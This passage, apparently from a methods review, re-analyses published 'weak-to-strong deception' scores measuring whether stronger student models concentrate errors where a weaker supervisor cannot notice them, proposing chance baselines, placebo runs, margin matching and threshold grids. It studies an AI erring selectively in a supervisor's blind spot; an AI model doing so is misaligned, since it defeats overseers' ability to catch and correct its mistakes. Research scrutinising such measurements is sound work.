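| PKU-SafeRLHF | SFT | RL | 0.0160 | 0.048 | 0.045 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | RL | SFT | 0.0136 | 0.032 | 0.026 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | RL | RL | 0.0880 | 0.399 | 0.486 |
| HH-RLHF | SFT | SFT | 0.0252 | 0.115 | 0.138 |
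| HH-RLHF | SFT | RL | 0.0406 | 0.214 | 0.238 |
| HH-RLHF | RL | SFT | 0.0250 | 0.114 | 0.132 |
| HH-RLHF | RL | RL | 0.0502 | 0.264 | 0.300 |

The prediction is close in every row, and the eight broad scores are in the same order as the eight variances. Broad deception in these experiments therefore measures little more than the spread of the student's confidence.

Blind-spot deception is more informative because it also depends on whether the student's confident errors fall in the band where the supervisor is unsure. Fewer of them tend to fall there when the student's confidence closely follows the supervisor's, since the two models then tend to be confidently wrong on the same pairs. Dividing the published covariances by the two models' spreads gives the correlation between their confidences. For the RL students on HH-RLHF, it is 0.52 with the SFT supervisor and 0.89 with the RL supervisor.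 The higher correlation would explain why the RL supervisor's student has the lower blind-spot score despite its higher variance. By the published scores, that student shares about 620 confident errors with its supervisor, while the SFT supervisor's student shares about 210.

It would also explain why covariance predicted the blind-spot score poorly. Covariance grows when either model's confidence is more spread out, and a wider spread in the student raises the score. But covariance also grows when the models agree more closely, which lowers the score. Dividing covariance by the spreads changes its rank correlation with the score from 0.595 to −0.64.

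Osooli and colleagues treat confident errors that both models share as inherited from the supervisor, but the evidence for this is thin. SFT students match SFT supervisors most closely, with correlations of 0.93 and 0.95, even though the supervisor labels used to train them may have been close to random. Both models belong to the Llama family, so they may assign high probability to the same texts because their pretraining was similar.

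### Rows that may be out of order

One of the paper's tables, which lists the average and standard deviation of each model's confidence, is inconsistent with the scores. For the RL student with an RL supervisor on PKU-SafeRLHF, the table gives an average of 0.502 and a standard deviation of 0.117. By Cantelli's inequality, at most about 18% of values can then lie below 0.25, whatever the shape of the distribution. But this student's blind-spot score of 0.457 implies 1,069 confident errors, or 21% of the 5,000 pairs.

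The rows may be in the wrong order. Reading the four student rows for each dataset from bottom to top makes every standard deviation match the square root of the variance in the main results. In that order, the student in question would have a standard deviation of 0.297, which is easily wide enough. Misplaced rows would not change the scores or the correlation of 0.929, because neither uses this table.

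The supervisors' standard deviations on HH-RLHF are too small to fit the scores, even after reordering. The main variances imply larger, more plausible standard deviations of 0.16 and 0.22. A bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.22 would make the RL supervisor confidently wrong on about 13% of the pairs, which is consistent with the minimum of 12% implied by its student's two scores.

### Using the variance in training

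Osooli and colleagues call their correlations exploratory because they come from eight settings that use one model family and only safety and harmlessness datasets. They describe student variance as a possible warning signal but did not test whether acting on it reduces errors. Their suggested next steps include penalising a wide spread of confidence during training and choosing whichever saved version of a model has the lowest variance.

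Either step could lower the score without making the student any more accurate. In the invented test of ten items, suppose that training halves the difference between the student's scores for the two answers in every pair. A signed confidence of 0.12 becomes 0.27 and one of 0.20 becomes 0.33, so items 3 and 5 no longer count as confident errors. The blind-spot score falls from 0.40 to 0, although the student still gives the same ten answers, five of them wrong. A test of these methods would also need to report the total number of errors in the supervisor's band, regardless of the student's confidence.

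## Checking a score against chance and region size

A deception score is evidence of selective losses only if it is higher than random losses would produce. A student that lost items at random would still lose some in the region that only the strong model knows, because that region contains part of the test. Yang and colleagues would treat that student's positive score as a sign of weak-to-strong deception, and by their definition they would be right.

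### The score that random losses would produce

The conflict tax can include only items that the reference student gets right, so random losses amount to a random draw from those items. The expected score is

expected score = items in the region that the reference student gets right / all items it gets right

In the invented test of 4,000 items from the section on conflicting goals, the reference student gets 3,000 items right, and 700 of those are in the region that only the strong model knows. If the student's 300 losses were random, the expected score would be 700/3,000 = 0.23, or about 70 losses in the region, with a standard deviation of about 7. The student lost 105 items there, for a score of 0.35. That is 1.5 times the expected score, and chance is very unlikely to explain it.

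The same comparison works for the other three regions. The last row gives each loss rate with its 95% margin of error.

| | Both know | Only strong model knows | Only supervisor knows | Neither knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference student right | 1,500 | 700 | 220 | 580 |
| Expected losses if random | 150 | 70 | 22 | 58 |
| Actual losses | 60 | 105 | 30 | 105 |
| Actual / expected | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
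| Loss rate | 4.0% ± 1.0 | 15.0% ± 2.6 | 13.6% ± 4.5 | 18.1% ± 3.1 |

The loss rate is highest where neither model knows the answer. That region also holds 35% of the conflict tax, despite having fewer items to lose. The student does at least as badly on items that the strong model doesn't know either, which would be hard to explain if a share of 0.35 meant that the student was exploiting the supervisor's ignorance.

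These margins of error are too wide for the test to rank the three regions on the right. It only clearly separates them from the region that both models know, where the student loses 4% of the items. Ordinary differences in difficulty could produce this pattern, because the items that both models know are probably the easiest.

Blind-spot deception, the score from Osooli and colleagues, is also a share of errors and needs the same check. By the estimate in the last section, about 95% of the PKU-SafeRLHF items lie in the supervisor's uncertainty band, so about 95% of a student's confident errors should fall there by chance. The student with the highest blind-spot score, 0.457, had a broad score of 0.486, so 94% of the errors counted in that student's broad score (0.457/0.486) fall in the band, close to the 95% expected by chance.

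### Whether scores grow faster than the region

Yang and colleagues anticipated part of the objection about region size. As the student got stronger, their scores grew faster than the region did, so they concluded that the larger region explains only part of the increase in scores.

Dividing their published SimPO scores by the size of the region gives a more detailed picture. GPT-2-XL was the supervisor in all six cases.

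| Student | Region's share of all test items | Explicit conflict: score | Score / share | Implicit conflict: score | Score / share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-2.7B | 8% | 0.10 | 1.3 | 0.19 | 2.4 |
| OPT-6.7B | 12% | 0.28 | 2.3 | 0.27 | 2.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 17% | 0.58 | 3.4 | 0.40 | 2.4 |

The score grows faster than the region under the explicit conflict, but at the same pace under the implicit conflict. In the implicit case, the ratio stays at about 2.4 from the weakest student to the strongest, so these scores are not evidence that stronger models are more selective.

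We would expect a constant ratio if the strong model's knowledge made no difference to the losses. With the supervisor fixed, a stronger model enlarges the region because it knows items that neither model knew before. In the invented test, the student loses 210 of the 1,280 supervisor-unknown items that the reference student gets right, or 16%. Suppose this rate is the same whether or not the strong model knows the answer. If the strong model knows 350 of these items, about 57 losses fall in the region and the score is 0.19. If it knows 700, about 115 losses fall there and the score is 0.38. The score doubles because the region doubles, even though the student's behaviour hasn't changed.

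The comparison also uses the wrong baseline, although the error is probably small. Yang and colleagues measured the region as a share of all test items, but the expected score depends on the region's share of the items that the reference student gets right. In the invented test, these shares are 25% and 23%. The difference could matter for the lowest score in the table, OPT-2.7B's explicit score of 0.10. If the reference student were right on 80% of all items and on every item in the region, an 8% region would make up 10% of its right answers, and that score would be exactly at chance.

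The other five scores are at least twice the region's share, and a correction of this size would not bring them down to chance. Region size alone therefore cannot explain most of the published scores. But a score above chance shows only that the student loses items at a higher rate in this region than elsewhere, which could happen for several reasons.

### Losses and repairs

The deception score counts losses but not repairs, which are the items that only the conflicted student gets right. This can make a general reshuffling of answers look like a loss.

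Such reshuffling is common when a model changes slightly. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with compressed versions of themselves, which store the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. On seven benchmarks, accuracy changed by no more than 2 percentage points, but up to 13.6% of the answers switched between right and wrong, in roughly equal numbers each way. The explanation is that a model's wrong answers change more easily than its right ones. Compressing Llama2-70b to 4 bits changed 5.0% of its right answers on the MMLU benchmark and 13.2% of its wrong ones. MMLU questions have four options, so a changed wrong answer often stays wrong, whereas in a preference pair, which has only two options, it always becomes right.

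Suppose that the conflicted student in the invented test loses the same 300 items but also repairs 200 that the reference student got wrong.

| | Both know | Only strong model knows | Only supervisor knows | Neither knows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losses | 60 | 105 | 30 | 105 | 300 |
| Repairs | 10 | 75 | 15 | 100 | 200 |
| Net loss | 50 | 30 | 15 | 5 | 100 |
| Share of net loss | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% | 100% |
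| Drop in accuracy, percentage points | 3.1 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Losses / (losses + repairs) | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.60 |

The deception score is still 0.35, but half of the net loss now falls where both models know the answer and the supervisor could detect it. Accuracy drops by about 3 points both there and where only the strong model knows the answer. Repairs offset almost all of the 105 losses where neither model knows the answer.

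The last row comes from a test of whether a modified model has become worse. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, look only at the items on which the original and modified models differ, and calculate the share that the modified model gets wrong. If the modification changes answers without making the model worse overall, this share should be about one half, like the share of heads in a series of coin tosses. In their experiments, the test could distinguish accuracy drops as small as 0.3 percentage points from chance.

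The test finds clear damage in the table where both models know the answer, because 60 of the 70 changes are losses and a fair coin would very rarely land heads 60 times in 70 tosses. The evidence is weaker where only the strong model knows the answer. There, 105 of the 180 changes are losses, and chance would produce at least this many about once in 65 attempts. Where neither model knows the answer, 105 losses out of 205 changes are no evidence of damage.

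Net losses are not always the better measure. If a student starts giving harmful answers to 105 requests, its better answers to 75 others do not undo the harm, and the supervisor would still miss all 105. But deciding whether the conflicting goal pushes the student in a harmful direction requires counting the repairs, which Yang and colleagues leave out of their score.

### Thin margins

Even a real net loss may fall in the supervisor-unknown region simply because the student's margin, its lead for the better answer, is small there. As an earlier section explained, unsure or inconsistent labels leave the margin small, and a small disturbance is enough to reverse it.

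The effect is large. Suppose a second round of training shifts every margin by a random amount, as often up as down, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The chance of losing an item depends on how confident the reference student was.

| Reference student's signed confidence | Margin | Chance of losing the item |
|---|---|---|
| 0.53 | 0.12 | 41% |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 21% |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 1.4% |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | less than 0.001% |

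The conflicted student's confidence fell to 0.30 on the electricity-theft pair, which is in the first row. The same shift in margin on an item where the reference student's confidence was 0.90 would have left the conflicted student at 0.77, still with the right answer.

Evidence from compressed models suggests that the number of thin margins matters more than the kind of disturbance. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, examined 802 altered copies of 19 open models and counted how often each copy's most probable next token differed from the original's. The alterations came from nine unrelated families, including rounding the weights, deleting some of them, removing whole layers and adding random noise. For small changes, the result follows approximately from

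share of choices that change ≈ ½ × density of margins near zero × average size of the shift

The factor of one half is needed because only shifts towards the other answer can change a choice, and the alterations lowered small margins almost exactly as often as they raised them. When the model, the text and the overall distance between the original and the copy were the same, all nine families changed the same number of choices to within about 5%.

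If fine-tuning on a second goal behaves similarly, a region with four times as many thin margins will lose about four times as many items, whatever the goal is. The similarity is an assumption, because Felicio did not study fine-tuning and a conflicting goal probably pushes margins in a preferred direction. But such a push also reverses the thinnest margins first.

### Matching items on their margin

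Researchers can check this explanation by comparing only items with similar margins. They sort the items that the reference student gets right by its signed confidence, and then compare loss rates between regions within each group. The invented test could look like this:

| Reference student's signed confidence | Both know: items | Lost | Only strong model knows: items | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
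| 0.50 to 0.75 | 150 | 33 (22%) | 450 | 100 (22%) |
| 0.75 to 1 | 1,350 | 27 (2%) | 250 | 5 (2%) |
| All | 1,500 | 60 (4%) | 700 | 105 (15%) |

Overall, the student loses items almost four times as often in the region where only the strong model knows the answer. But the loss rate for thin-margin items is the same in both regions, and so is the rate for wide-margin items. The whole difference arises because thin margins make up 64% of the items in that region and 10% in the other. If the student had instead lost 30 of the 250 wide-margin items (12%), thin margins could not explain the difference, and there would be reason to suspect something more selective.

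Two groups are too few for a real test, because items with a confidence of 0.52 and 0.74 would count as matched. The reference student's margins also depend partly on chance. It would get some of its barely correct items wrong if researchers trained it again. Averaging the margins of several reference students would give a steadier measure.

Yang and colleagues took the items that the reference student got right, plotted them by the supervisor's and the ceiling model's confidence, and marked the lost ones. The plots show which region each loss falls in but not the reference student's margin, so readers can't use them to match items on it.

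Matching tests only whether the student is selective. It doesn't test whether the losses are dangerous, since the supervisor would miss the same 105 errors even if thin margins caused all of them. The cause matters for choosing a remedy, because better labels would widen thin margins but might not stop a student from selectively giving up items it held firmly.

### Placebo scores

A student may lose items without any conflicting goal, because two training runs rarely produce the same model. The runs can differ because of the random seed, the number that sets the order of the training examples and the starting values of any new weights. A student's score should therefore be compared with the score that chance alone would produce.

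To calculate a placebo score, researchers train two reference students on the same labels with different seeds, then apply the usual formula as if the second were the conflicted student. Any losses are then due to retraining alone. If the second student lost 150 items in the invented test, 50 of them in the region that only the strong model knows, the placebo score would be 0.33. A real score of 0.35 would then be almost no evidence of where the conflicting goal causes losses, although the rise from 150 losses to 300 would show that it causes some.

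Earlier experiments suggest that such losses are not negligible. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) studies language-model updates and, like the conflict tax, counts the items that go from right to wrong. Changing only the seed of a BERT model caused such losses on up to 3.56% of the test items. For more complex outputs, *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) reports a loss of at least 1.55%. On a test of 4,000 items, these rates would produce 142 and 62 losses.

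The size of the effect varies widely between tasks. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (Zhou, Savova and Wang, 2025) trained RoBERTa-large with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. On the classification tasks, two runs gave the same answer on 68% to 98% of the items, depending on the task. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, average accuracy was 85.1% and barely changed from run to run, but two runs were both right on only 82.4% of the items. On average, each run missed 2.6% of the items that another got right. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the figure was 10.5%. Scaled to 4,000 items, these rates give a placebo conflict tax of about 105 items for BoolQ and 420 for WiC, compared with 300 in the invented test.

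These models are older and smaller than most students in weak-to-strong experiments, so the rates may not apply to them. Students that start from the same pretrained model and train for a single pass could differ less.

A change of seed also disturbs a student less than a second goal does, so a closer placebo is a second goal unrelated to harmlessness, such as preferring grammatical answers. Researchers would train on as many of these pairs as they used for helpfulness, and adjust the amount of training until the student changes about as many answers in total as it did with helpfulness. If the score is the same as with helpfulness, something other than the conflict between the two goals is concentrating the losses. For the explicit conflict, the equivalent placebo would be an extra loss term of the same size that favours one of the two answers at random.

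Researchers could also make a placebo without any training, by adding random noise to the reference student's weights until it loses as many items as the conflicted student. They would then calculate the score. Felicio used noise as a baseline in this way and found that standard compression methods shifted margins about as much as noise that changed the model's probabilities by the same overall amount.

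### How many lost items a score needs

The precision of a deception score depends on the number of lost items and not on the size of the test. Its 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(score × (1 − score) / number of lost items)

With 300 lost items, a score of 0.35 has a margin of 0.05, so the interval runs from 0.30 to 0.40 and excludes the chance level of 0.23. With 40 lost items, the margin is 0.15 and the interval runs from 0.20 to 0.50, which includes the chance level. The interval around 0.35 excludes 0.23 once there are about 65 lost items.

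The number of lost items can easily be this small, because the most accurate students make few errors. If OPT-2.7B lost 40 items under the implicit conflict, its score of 0.19 would have an interval from 0.07 to 0.31, which includes the region's share of 8%. The difference between the explicit scores of 0.10 for OPT-2.7B and 0.58 for Mistral-7B is more robust, because their intervals would not overlap even with 40 lost items each.

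These margins cover only the choice of test items, not differences between training runs. Yang and colleagues report a single run of each experiment. A second run could give a different conflict tax and score, and the first run's results cannot show how different. The published scores are also not fully independent. Students with the same supervisor share its labels, its known region and the test items, so a peculiarity of that supervisor can shift their scores in the same direction.

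Reports of such results can follow the example of *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), which studies how far a decision-making model can be compressed before its decisions change. The paper gives the number of changed decisions as well as the rate, because changes are rare under mild compression. It uses Wilson intervals, which are more reliable than the formula above when counts are small. It also reruns the uncompressed model with different batch sizes and row orders to measure how many decisions change without compression. A similar report for a deception score would give, for each region, the losses, the repairs and the number of items the reference student got right, along with the scores from several pairs of students.

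### Two experiments that help to choose between explanations

Yang and colleagues did not run these controls, but two of their other experiments are relevant. In one, the deception scores fell when they halved the weight of the explicit conflict from 0.5 to 0.25. Random losses would not produce this result, because the score is a share of the items the student loses and does not depend on their total number. A stronger random disturbance would even tend to lower the score, because it would begin to reverse wider margins, most of which lie where both models know the answer.

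The explicit conflict therefore seems to direct losses towards the region that only the strong model knows, but its design alone may explain this. As an earlier section showed, the extra loss mostly reinforces errors where the supervisor is wrong or unsure. Reinforcing errors more strongly on those pairs would raise the score even if the student had no information about what the supervisor knows.

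The other experiment used the filter described earlier to remove every training pair that the supervisor did not know. Under the implicit conflict, the scores stayed about the same. The possible explanations predict different results for this experiment.

| Explanation for the score | Predicted effect of the filter | Fit with the result |
|---|---|---|
| The region is large | Little change, because the filter does not move the region's boundaries | Fits, but cannot explain scores well above chance |
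| The student copies wrong labels | A clear fall | Poor |
| Thin margins where the supervisor is unsure | Little change, because the student gets almost no training on such items | Good |
| The student infers what the supervisor knows | Little change, if the remaining pairs reveal it | Good |

Of the possible causes, the result most weakens the case for copied labels. They may still contribute when students train on all the data, because the filter also removed correct labels on which the supervisor was unsure, and this could have replaced one cause with another. The score is also a share, so it could stay the same even if the number of lost items fell by half. A fair test of the filter would also compare the counts.

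Yang and colleagues favour the last explanation in the table. Thin margins explain the result with fewer assumptions, and they also fit the results of the other two attempts to lower the score. Giving less weight to unsure labels also weakens training on the items with the thinnest margins, and it had little effect on the score. Training through an intermediate model, which did lower the score, probably widens the margins.

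Neither experiment rules out a student that infers what its supervisor knows. The two remaining explanations predict different errors. If thin margins are the cause, the student would miss items that the reference student barely got right, in every region. A student that deliberately gave up accuracy where the supervisor could not notice would also miss items that the reference student got right by a wide margin, and would miss them more often where only the strong model knows the answer. Repeating the filtered experiment with several seeds and matching items on their margins would show which pattern occurs.

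## Testing whether the conclusion survives other definitions

A deception score can be well above chance and still depend on how researchers define it. They have to choose a confidence threshold, a rule for what the supervisor knows, and which kind of error counts. Other reasonable choices could change the size of the score, the ranking of training methods, or the direction of a trend, though not always all three. If a new threshold halved every score, for example, the ranking would stay the same, but a claim that half of a student's losses escape the supervisor would no longer hold.

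### Changing the confidence threshold

Yang and colleagues usually set the threshold at 0.75, but they also scored their reward-model and SimPO experiments at 0.70, 0.80 and 0.85. The scores changed slightly, but at every threshold they rose as the capability gap between student and supervisor widened. Yang and colleagues conclude that the pattern does not depend on the threshold.

This is weaker support than four separate experiments would give. A student loses an item when its signed confidence falls below 0.5, so the conflict tax is the same at every threshold, and only the number of lost items inside the region changes.

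There is also reason to expect small changes, because Yang and colleagues use the same threshold for the supervisor and the ceiling model, with opposite effects on the score. Raising the supervisor's threshold enlarges the supervisor-unknown region, which can only raise the score or leave it unchanged, while raising the ceiling model's threshold shrinks the strong-known region, which can only lower the score or leave it unchanged. When both thresholds move together, these effects partly cancel.

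The next table shows this for the invented test in which the conflicted student loses 300 items. Each cell gives the number of lost items that only the strong model knows, with the deception score in brackets.

| Ceiling model's threshold | Supervisor's threshold: 0.5 | Supervisor's threshold: 0.75 | Supervisor's threshold: 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 (0.33) | 165 (0.55) | 220 (0.73) |
| 0.75 | 65 (0.22) | 105 (0.35) | 145 (0.48) |
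| 0.9 | 35 (0.12) | 60 (0.20) | 80 (0.27) |

The score would look stable with a shared threshold (0.33, 0.35 or 0.27), but it ranges from 0.12 to 0.73 with separate thresholds. The expected score from random losses also changes, so a higher score in one cell is not necessarily stronger evidence.

Separate thresholds matter because the same confidence can mean different things in two models. Greater confidence in stronger models can also raise the score by itself. To test whether this explains the trend, researchers could set each ceiling model's threshold so that the same share of test items counts as strong-known. If the scores still rose with the student's strength, a larger strong-known region could not be the cause.

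Yang and colleagues did not try a threshold of 0.5, which would base the rule on correctness, as Goel and colleagues did. The region would then contain the items that only the ceiling model gets right. Lowering only the supervisor's threshold to 0.5 would be more informative, because it would separate the items the supervisor gets wrong from those it barely gets right. In the invented test, this reduces the number of lost items in the region from 105 to 65. The supervisor gets the other 40 right, so copied mistakes are a less likely explanation for them.

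Such a region can be very small. In the reward-model experiments with GPT-2-XL as the supervisor, the region could contain fewer than 200 of the 4,000 test items.

As the ceiling model's threshold approaches 1, the strong-known region empties and the score falls to 0, whatever the student does. Raising the threshold also fails to remove items with small margins, so it can't replace matching items on the reference student's margin. The electricity-theft pair, which the reference student barely got right, stays in the region at every shared threshold from 0.5 to 0.99.

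### Changing the strength of the conflict

Yang and colleagues found that an explicit-conflict weight of 0.5 gave higher scores than 0.25 in SimPO experiments with four supervisors and students up to Mistral-7B. Unlike a change of threshold, this comparison required new training runs, so the lost items could also change. Results at only two weights cannot show whether the score keeps rising or levels off above 0.5.

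In the reward-model experiments, it would be useful to vary the weight and the threshold together. By the earlier calculation for a single training pair, the explicit conflict can keep a student on the wrong answer only if

supervisor's signed confidence < 0.5 × (1 + α)

where α is the weight. At the main setting of 0.5, this limit equals the supervisor's threshold of 0.75, so the loss function alone could produce the pattern.

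With α at 0.25, the limit falls to 0.625. If the loss function explains the pattern, the student should now lose few items on which the supervisor's confidence is between 0.625 and 0.75, even though the supervisor still counts as not knowing them. If the student lost these items as often as before, the loss function would be a poor explanation. The SimPO comparison cannot test this because SimPO uses a different loss function.

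### Why a blind-spot score rises and then falls

Osooli and colleagues tested values of τ from 0.10 to 0.49. The RL student with an RL supervisor has the highest blind-spot score on PKU-SafeRLHF. Over that range, the score rises from 0.477 to 0.525 and then falls to 0.023.

The table splits this student's broad errors into blind-spot errors and those on which the supervisor is confidently wrong. The counts at 0.25 are calculated from the published scores.

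| τ | Supervisor's uncertainty band | Student's confidence must be below | Broad errors | Supervisor confidently wrong | Blind-spot errors | Blind-spot score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.40 | 1,722 | 607 | 1,115 | 0.477 |
| 0.20 | 0.30 to 0.70 | 0.30 | 1,361 | 132 | 1,229 | 0.525 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.25 | 1,137 | 68 | 1,069 | 0.457 |
| 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.80 | 0.20 | 898 | 51 | 847 | 0.362 |
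| 0.40 | 0.10 to 0.90 | 0.10 | 462 | 20 | 442 | 0.189 |
| 0.49 | 0.01 to 0.99 | 0.01 | 62 | 9 | 53 | 0.023 |

Increasing τ widens the supervisor's band, which admits more errors, but it also excludes some by requiring the student to be more confident in them. Between 0.10 and 0.20, the number of broad errors fell by 361, but the number excluded because the supervisor was confidently wrong fell by 475, so the blind-spot count rose by 114. At 0.20, the band already contained 90% of the broad errors. Raising τ further could therefore add few errors, and the stricter requirement on the student reduced the score.

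Any blind-spot score above zero must rise and then fall as τ increases, because the band is empty at τ = 0 and no error can be confident enough to count at τ = 0.5. The other seven scores are all lower at 0.20 than at 0.10, so they peak earlier. A larger τ sets a stricter test for the student's errors but also widens the band, so at 0.49 a supervisor with a signed confidence of 0.98 still counts as unsure. Separate thresholds for the band and the student's errors would let researchers vary each independently.

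The same student has the highest score on PKU-SafeRLHF at every τ, but the size of the gap depends on τ. Its score is about 4 times the runner-up's at τ = 0.10, 24 times at 0.25 and more than 200 times at 0.40, where only two of the runner-up's errors count. The data support a claim about which student scores highest, but not about how many times worse it is.

The link between the student's variance and its blind-spot score also depends on τ. Recalculating the rank correlation from the published results gives 0.69 at τ = 0.10, 0.88 at 0.20, 0.93 at both 0.25 and 0.30, 0.98 at 0.40 and 0.85 at 0.49. At all six values, it is positive and higher than the correlation for the risk bound. At τ = 0.10, however, its p-value would be about 0.06, compared with the 0.001 that Osooli and colleagues report at τ = 0.25.

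### A definition that reverses a ranking

On HH-RLHF, the ranking of the two RL students depends on whether their score includes errors on which the supervisor is confidently wrong.

| τ | Blind-spot score, SFT supervisor | Blind-spot score, RL supervisor | Broad score, SFT supervisor | Broad score, RL supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.261 | 0.133 | 0.553 | 0.663 |
| 0.20 | 0.219 | 0.095 | 0.338 | 0.398 |
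| 0.25 | 0.162 | 0.073 | 0.238 | 0.300 |
| 0.30 | 0.127 | 0.061 | 0.172 | 0.228 |
| 0.40 | 0.051 | 0.027 | 0.064 | 0.109 |
| 0.49 | 0.009 | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.027 |

At every τ, the SFT supervisor's student has the higher blind-spot score and the RL supervisor's student has the higher broad score. Testing more thresholds with only one of these scores would make its ranking look secure without revealing that the other score reverses it.

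The cause is that only the broad score counts confident errors shared by the student and supervisor. At τ = 0.25, blind-spot errors make up 24% of the broad errors with the RL supervisor (0.073 of 0.300) and 68% with the SFT supervisor (0.162 of 0.238). For the highest-scoring student on PKU-SafeRLHF, the share is 94%, so the choice of score hardly affects that student's result.

The choice of test items is unlikely to explain the reversal, because the smaller of the two gaps at τ = 0.25, between broad scores of 0.238 and 0.300, is about five times its standard error. Differences in region size do not explain it either. If the supervisors' confidences follow bell curves with the published variances, the band contains about 87% of the items for the SFT supervisor and 74% for the RL supervisor. The SFT supervisor's student would then make confident errors on about 10% of the items in its supervisor's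 band, compared with about 5% for the RL supervisor's student.

If the aim is to exclude inherited errors, as Osooli and colleagues intend, the SFT supervisor gives the worse result. A developer who wants fewer confident errors that the supervisor might miss should use the broad score, and would therefore choose the SFT supervisor.

### Results on newer models

As of December 2026, no published work appears to have replicated either score on newer models. The most recent models with a published score are from the Llama 3 family, which dates from 2024. Yang and colleagues scored their Llama students only at a threshold of 0.75, so the effect of other thresholds is unknown even for those models.

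Other researchers have reproduced the basic effect of weak-to-strong training. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, found consistent weak-to-strong generalization across 21 language datasets when Qwen1.5 0.5B supervised Llama 3 8B. Of the several training changes it tried, only the loss that reinforces the student's own confident predictions showed possible signs of consistent improvement. Goel and colleagues based their setup on this work, but their experiments have no conflicting goal, so they do not test the deception score.

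*When Agents Collude* (2026) uses a more ordinary definition of deception in weak-to-strong training. A weaker model trained for honesty supervises a stronger one on the stronger model's own behaviour. The tests measure whether the resulting agents take misaligned actions, report them deceptively and persist when questioned. These tests could show whether the stronger model misleads people, but not whether its errors occur where its supervisor is unsure.

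### Running a grid of definitions

Researchers can test many definitions without training more models. If they store the signed confidences of the supervisor, the ceiling model and both students on 4,000 items, they can use those 16,000 numbers to calculate the deception score under any threshold. New seeds, conflict strengths and model families require more training, so researchers can test these in a smaller set of experiments.

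The first step is to fix the main definition before seeing the test results. It should include the rule for each region, the thresholds, the errors that count and the conclusion to be tested. Otherwise, researchers could search a large grid of definitions for the most striking score and then find reasons to prefer the one that produced it. As a precedent, *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), a study of deception in language models, registered four of its five experiments before collecting the reported data. It discloses that the analysis rules for the other experiment were settled after collection had begun, and it retracts an earlier interpretation that relied on wrongly matched records.

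The grid should vary the rules as well as the thresholds. A reasonable grid would combine supervisor thresholds of 0.5, 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9 with the same four thresholds for the ceiling model, then repeat the analysis with calibrated confidences and with quantile cut-offs. For scores that count only confident errors, it should also vary the student's threshold separately and compute the score with and without errors on which the supervisor is confidently wrong.

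Researchers should report the region sizes and raw counts for each cell, and set in advance a minimum count below which they draw no conclusion. At τ = 0.49, for example, three of the four PKU-SafeRLHF students have no blind-spot errors, so the scores cannot rank them. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), which studies how confident models are when they deceive, requires at least five valid pairs for its confidence comparisons. Five pairs are enough to exclude empty comparisons, but a precise deception score needs many more lost items.

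Finally, researchers should state which conclusions hold throughout the grid and which depend on a definition. For the scores from Osooli and colleagues, the result would look like this:

| Conclusion | Blind-spot score | Broad score |
|---|---|---|
| RL students score higher than SFT students with the same supervisor and dataset | Holds from 0.10 to 0.40, with ties at 0.49 | Holds from 0.10 to 0.40, with ties at 0.49 |
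| For RL students on PKU-SafeRLHF, the RL supervisor gives the higher score | Holds at every τ | Holds at every τ |
| For RL students on HH-RLHF, the RL supervisor gives the higher score | False at every τ | Holds at every τ |
| For SFT students, the RL supervisor gives the higher score | Holds from 0.10 to 0.30 | False from 0.10 to 0.30, often by a very small margin |

The first two conclusions hold whichever of these scores is used, although they come from only one pair of models. Any report of the third should name the score used. The fourth is too fragile to report as a general result.

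The same approach works for new models. For example, *Confidently Deceptive* reports that its main pattern appeared in DeepSeek-R1 in all four comparisons, though only marginally in two. Two other models produced too few usable deceptive responses for a reliable comparison, so the paper does not count them as replications.

### Reporting checklist

- Give the main definition, say when you fixed it and list any later changes.
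- Name the models that set the regions, the data that trained them and the formula for their confidence.
- Report the size of every region and the number of items the reference student gets right in it.
- Give losses, repairs and total errors as counts alongside each score.
- Compare each score with the one expected from random losses and with placebo scores from retraining.
- Vary the thresholds for the supervisor, the ceiling model and the student separately.
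- Show results with and without the items on which the supervisor is confidently wrong.
- Report the spread between training runs, and say which model families you tested.
- State separately whether the size, the ranking and the trend hold across the grid.
- Publish the confidences for each item so that others can apply their own definitions.

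## Getting trustworthy labels where the supervisor cannot judge

All the scores by region require true labels in the region where the supervisor cannot provide them. Experiments use a small model as the supervisor on tasks with known answers, so researchers can hide the true labels during training and use them later for scoring. If the supervisor is a person or the best model available, there may be no labels better than the supervisor's own.

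Researchers can't compute signed confidence when nobody knows which answer is correct. They can still measure how unsure the supervisor is by asking it, repeating the question, or using a classifier that predicts what it knows. These methods can find the uncertainty band, but they can't separate items the supervisor gets confidently right from those it gets confidently wrong. In the invented test of 100 items, the supervisor would seem to know 65 but would get 15 of those wrong.

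Researchers also can't identify the strong-known region, because the ceiling model has to train on true labels. They could train it on easier items that people can label, but they could not check whether its confidence on harder items was justified.

### How label errors create false divergence

Imperfect labels can make a student look selective when it isn't. Suppose a student gets 10% of the items wrong in every region, and the labels contain mistakes unrelated to the student's. On a task with two possible answers, an item counts as an error when either the student or the label is wrong, but not when both are:

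measured error = e × (1 − n) + (1 − e) × n

Here e is the student's true error rate and n is the share of wrong labels.

| | Supervisor-known region | Supervisor-unknown region |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 2% | 20% |
| Student wrong, label right | 9.8% | 8% |
| Student right, label wrong | 1.8% | 18% |
| Measured error | 11.6% | 26% |

The student seems to fail more than twice as often on questions where the supervisor doesn't know the answer. On those questions, 18 of every 26 measured errors are correct answers scored against a wrong label.

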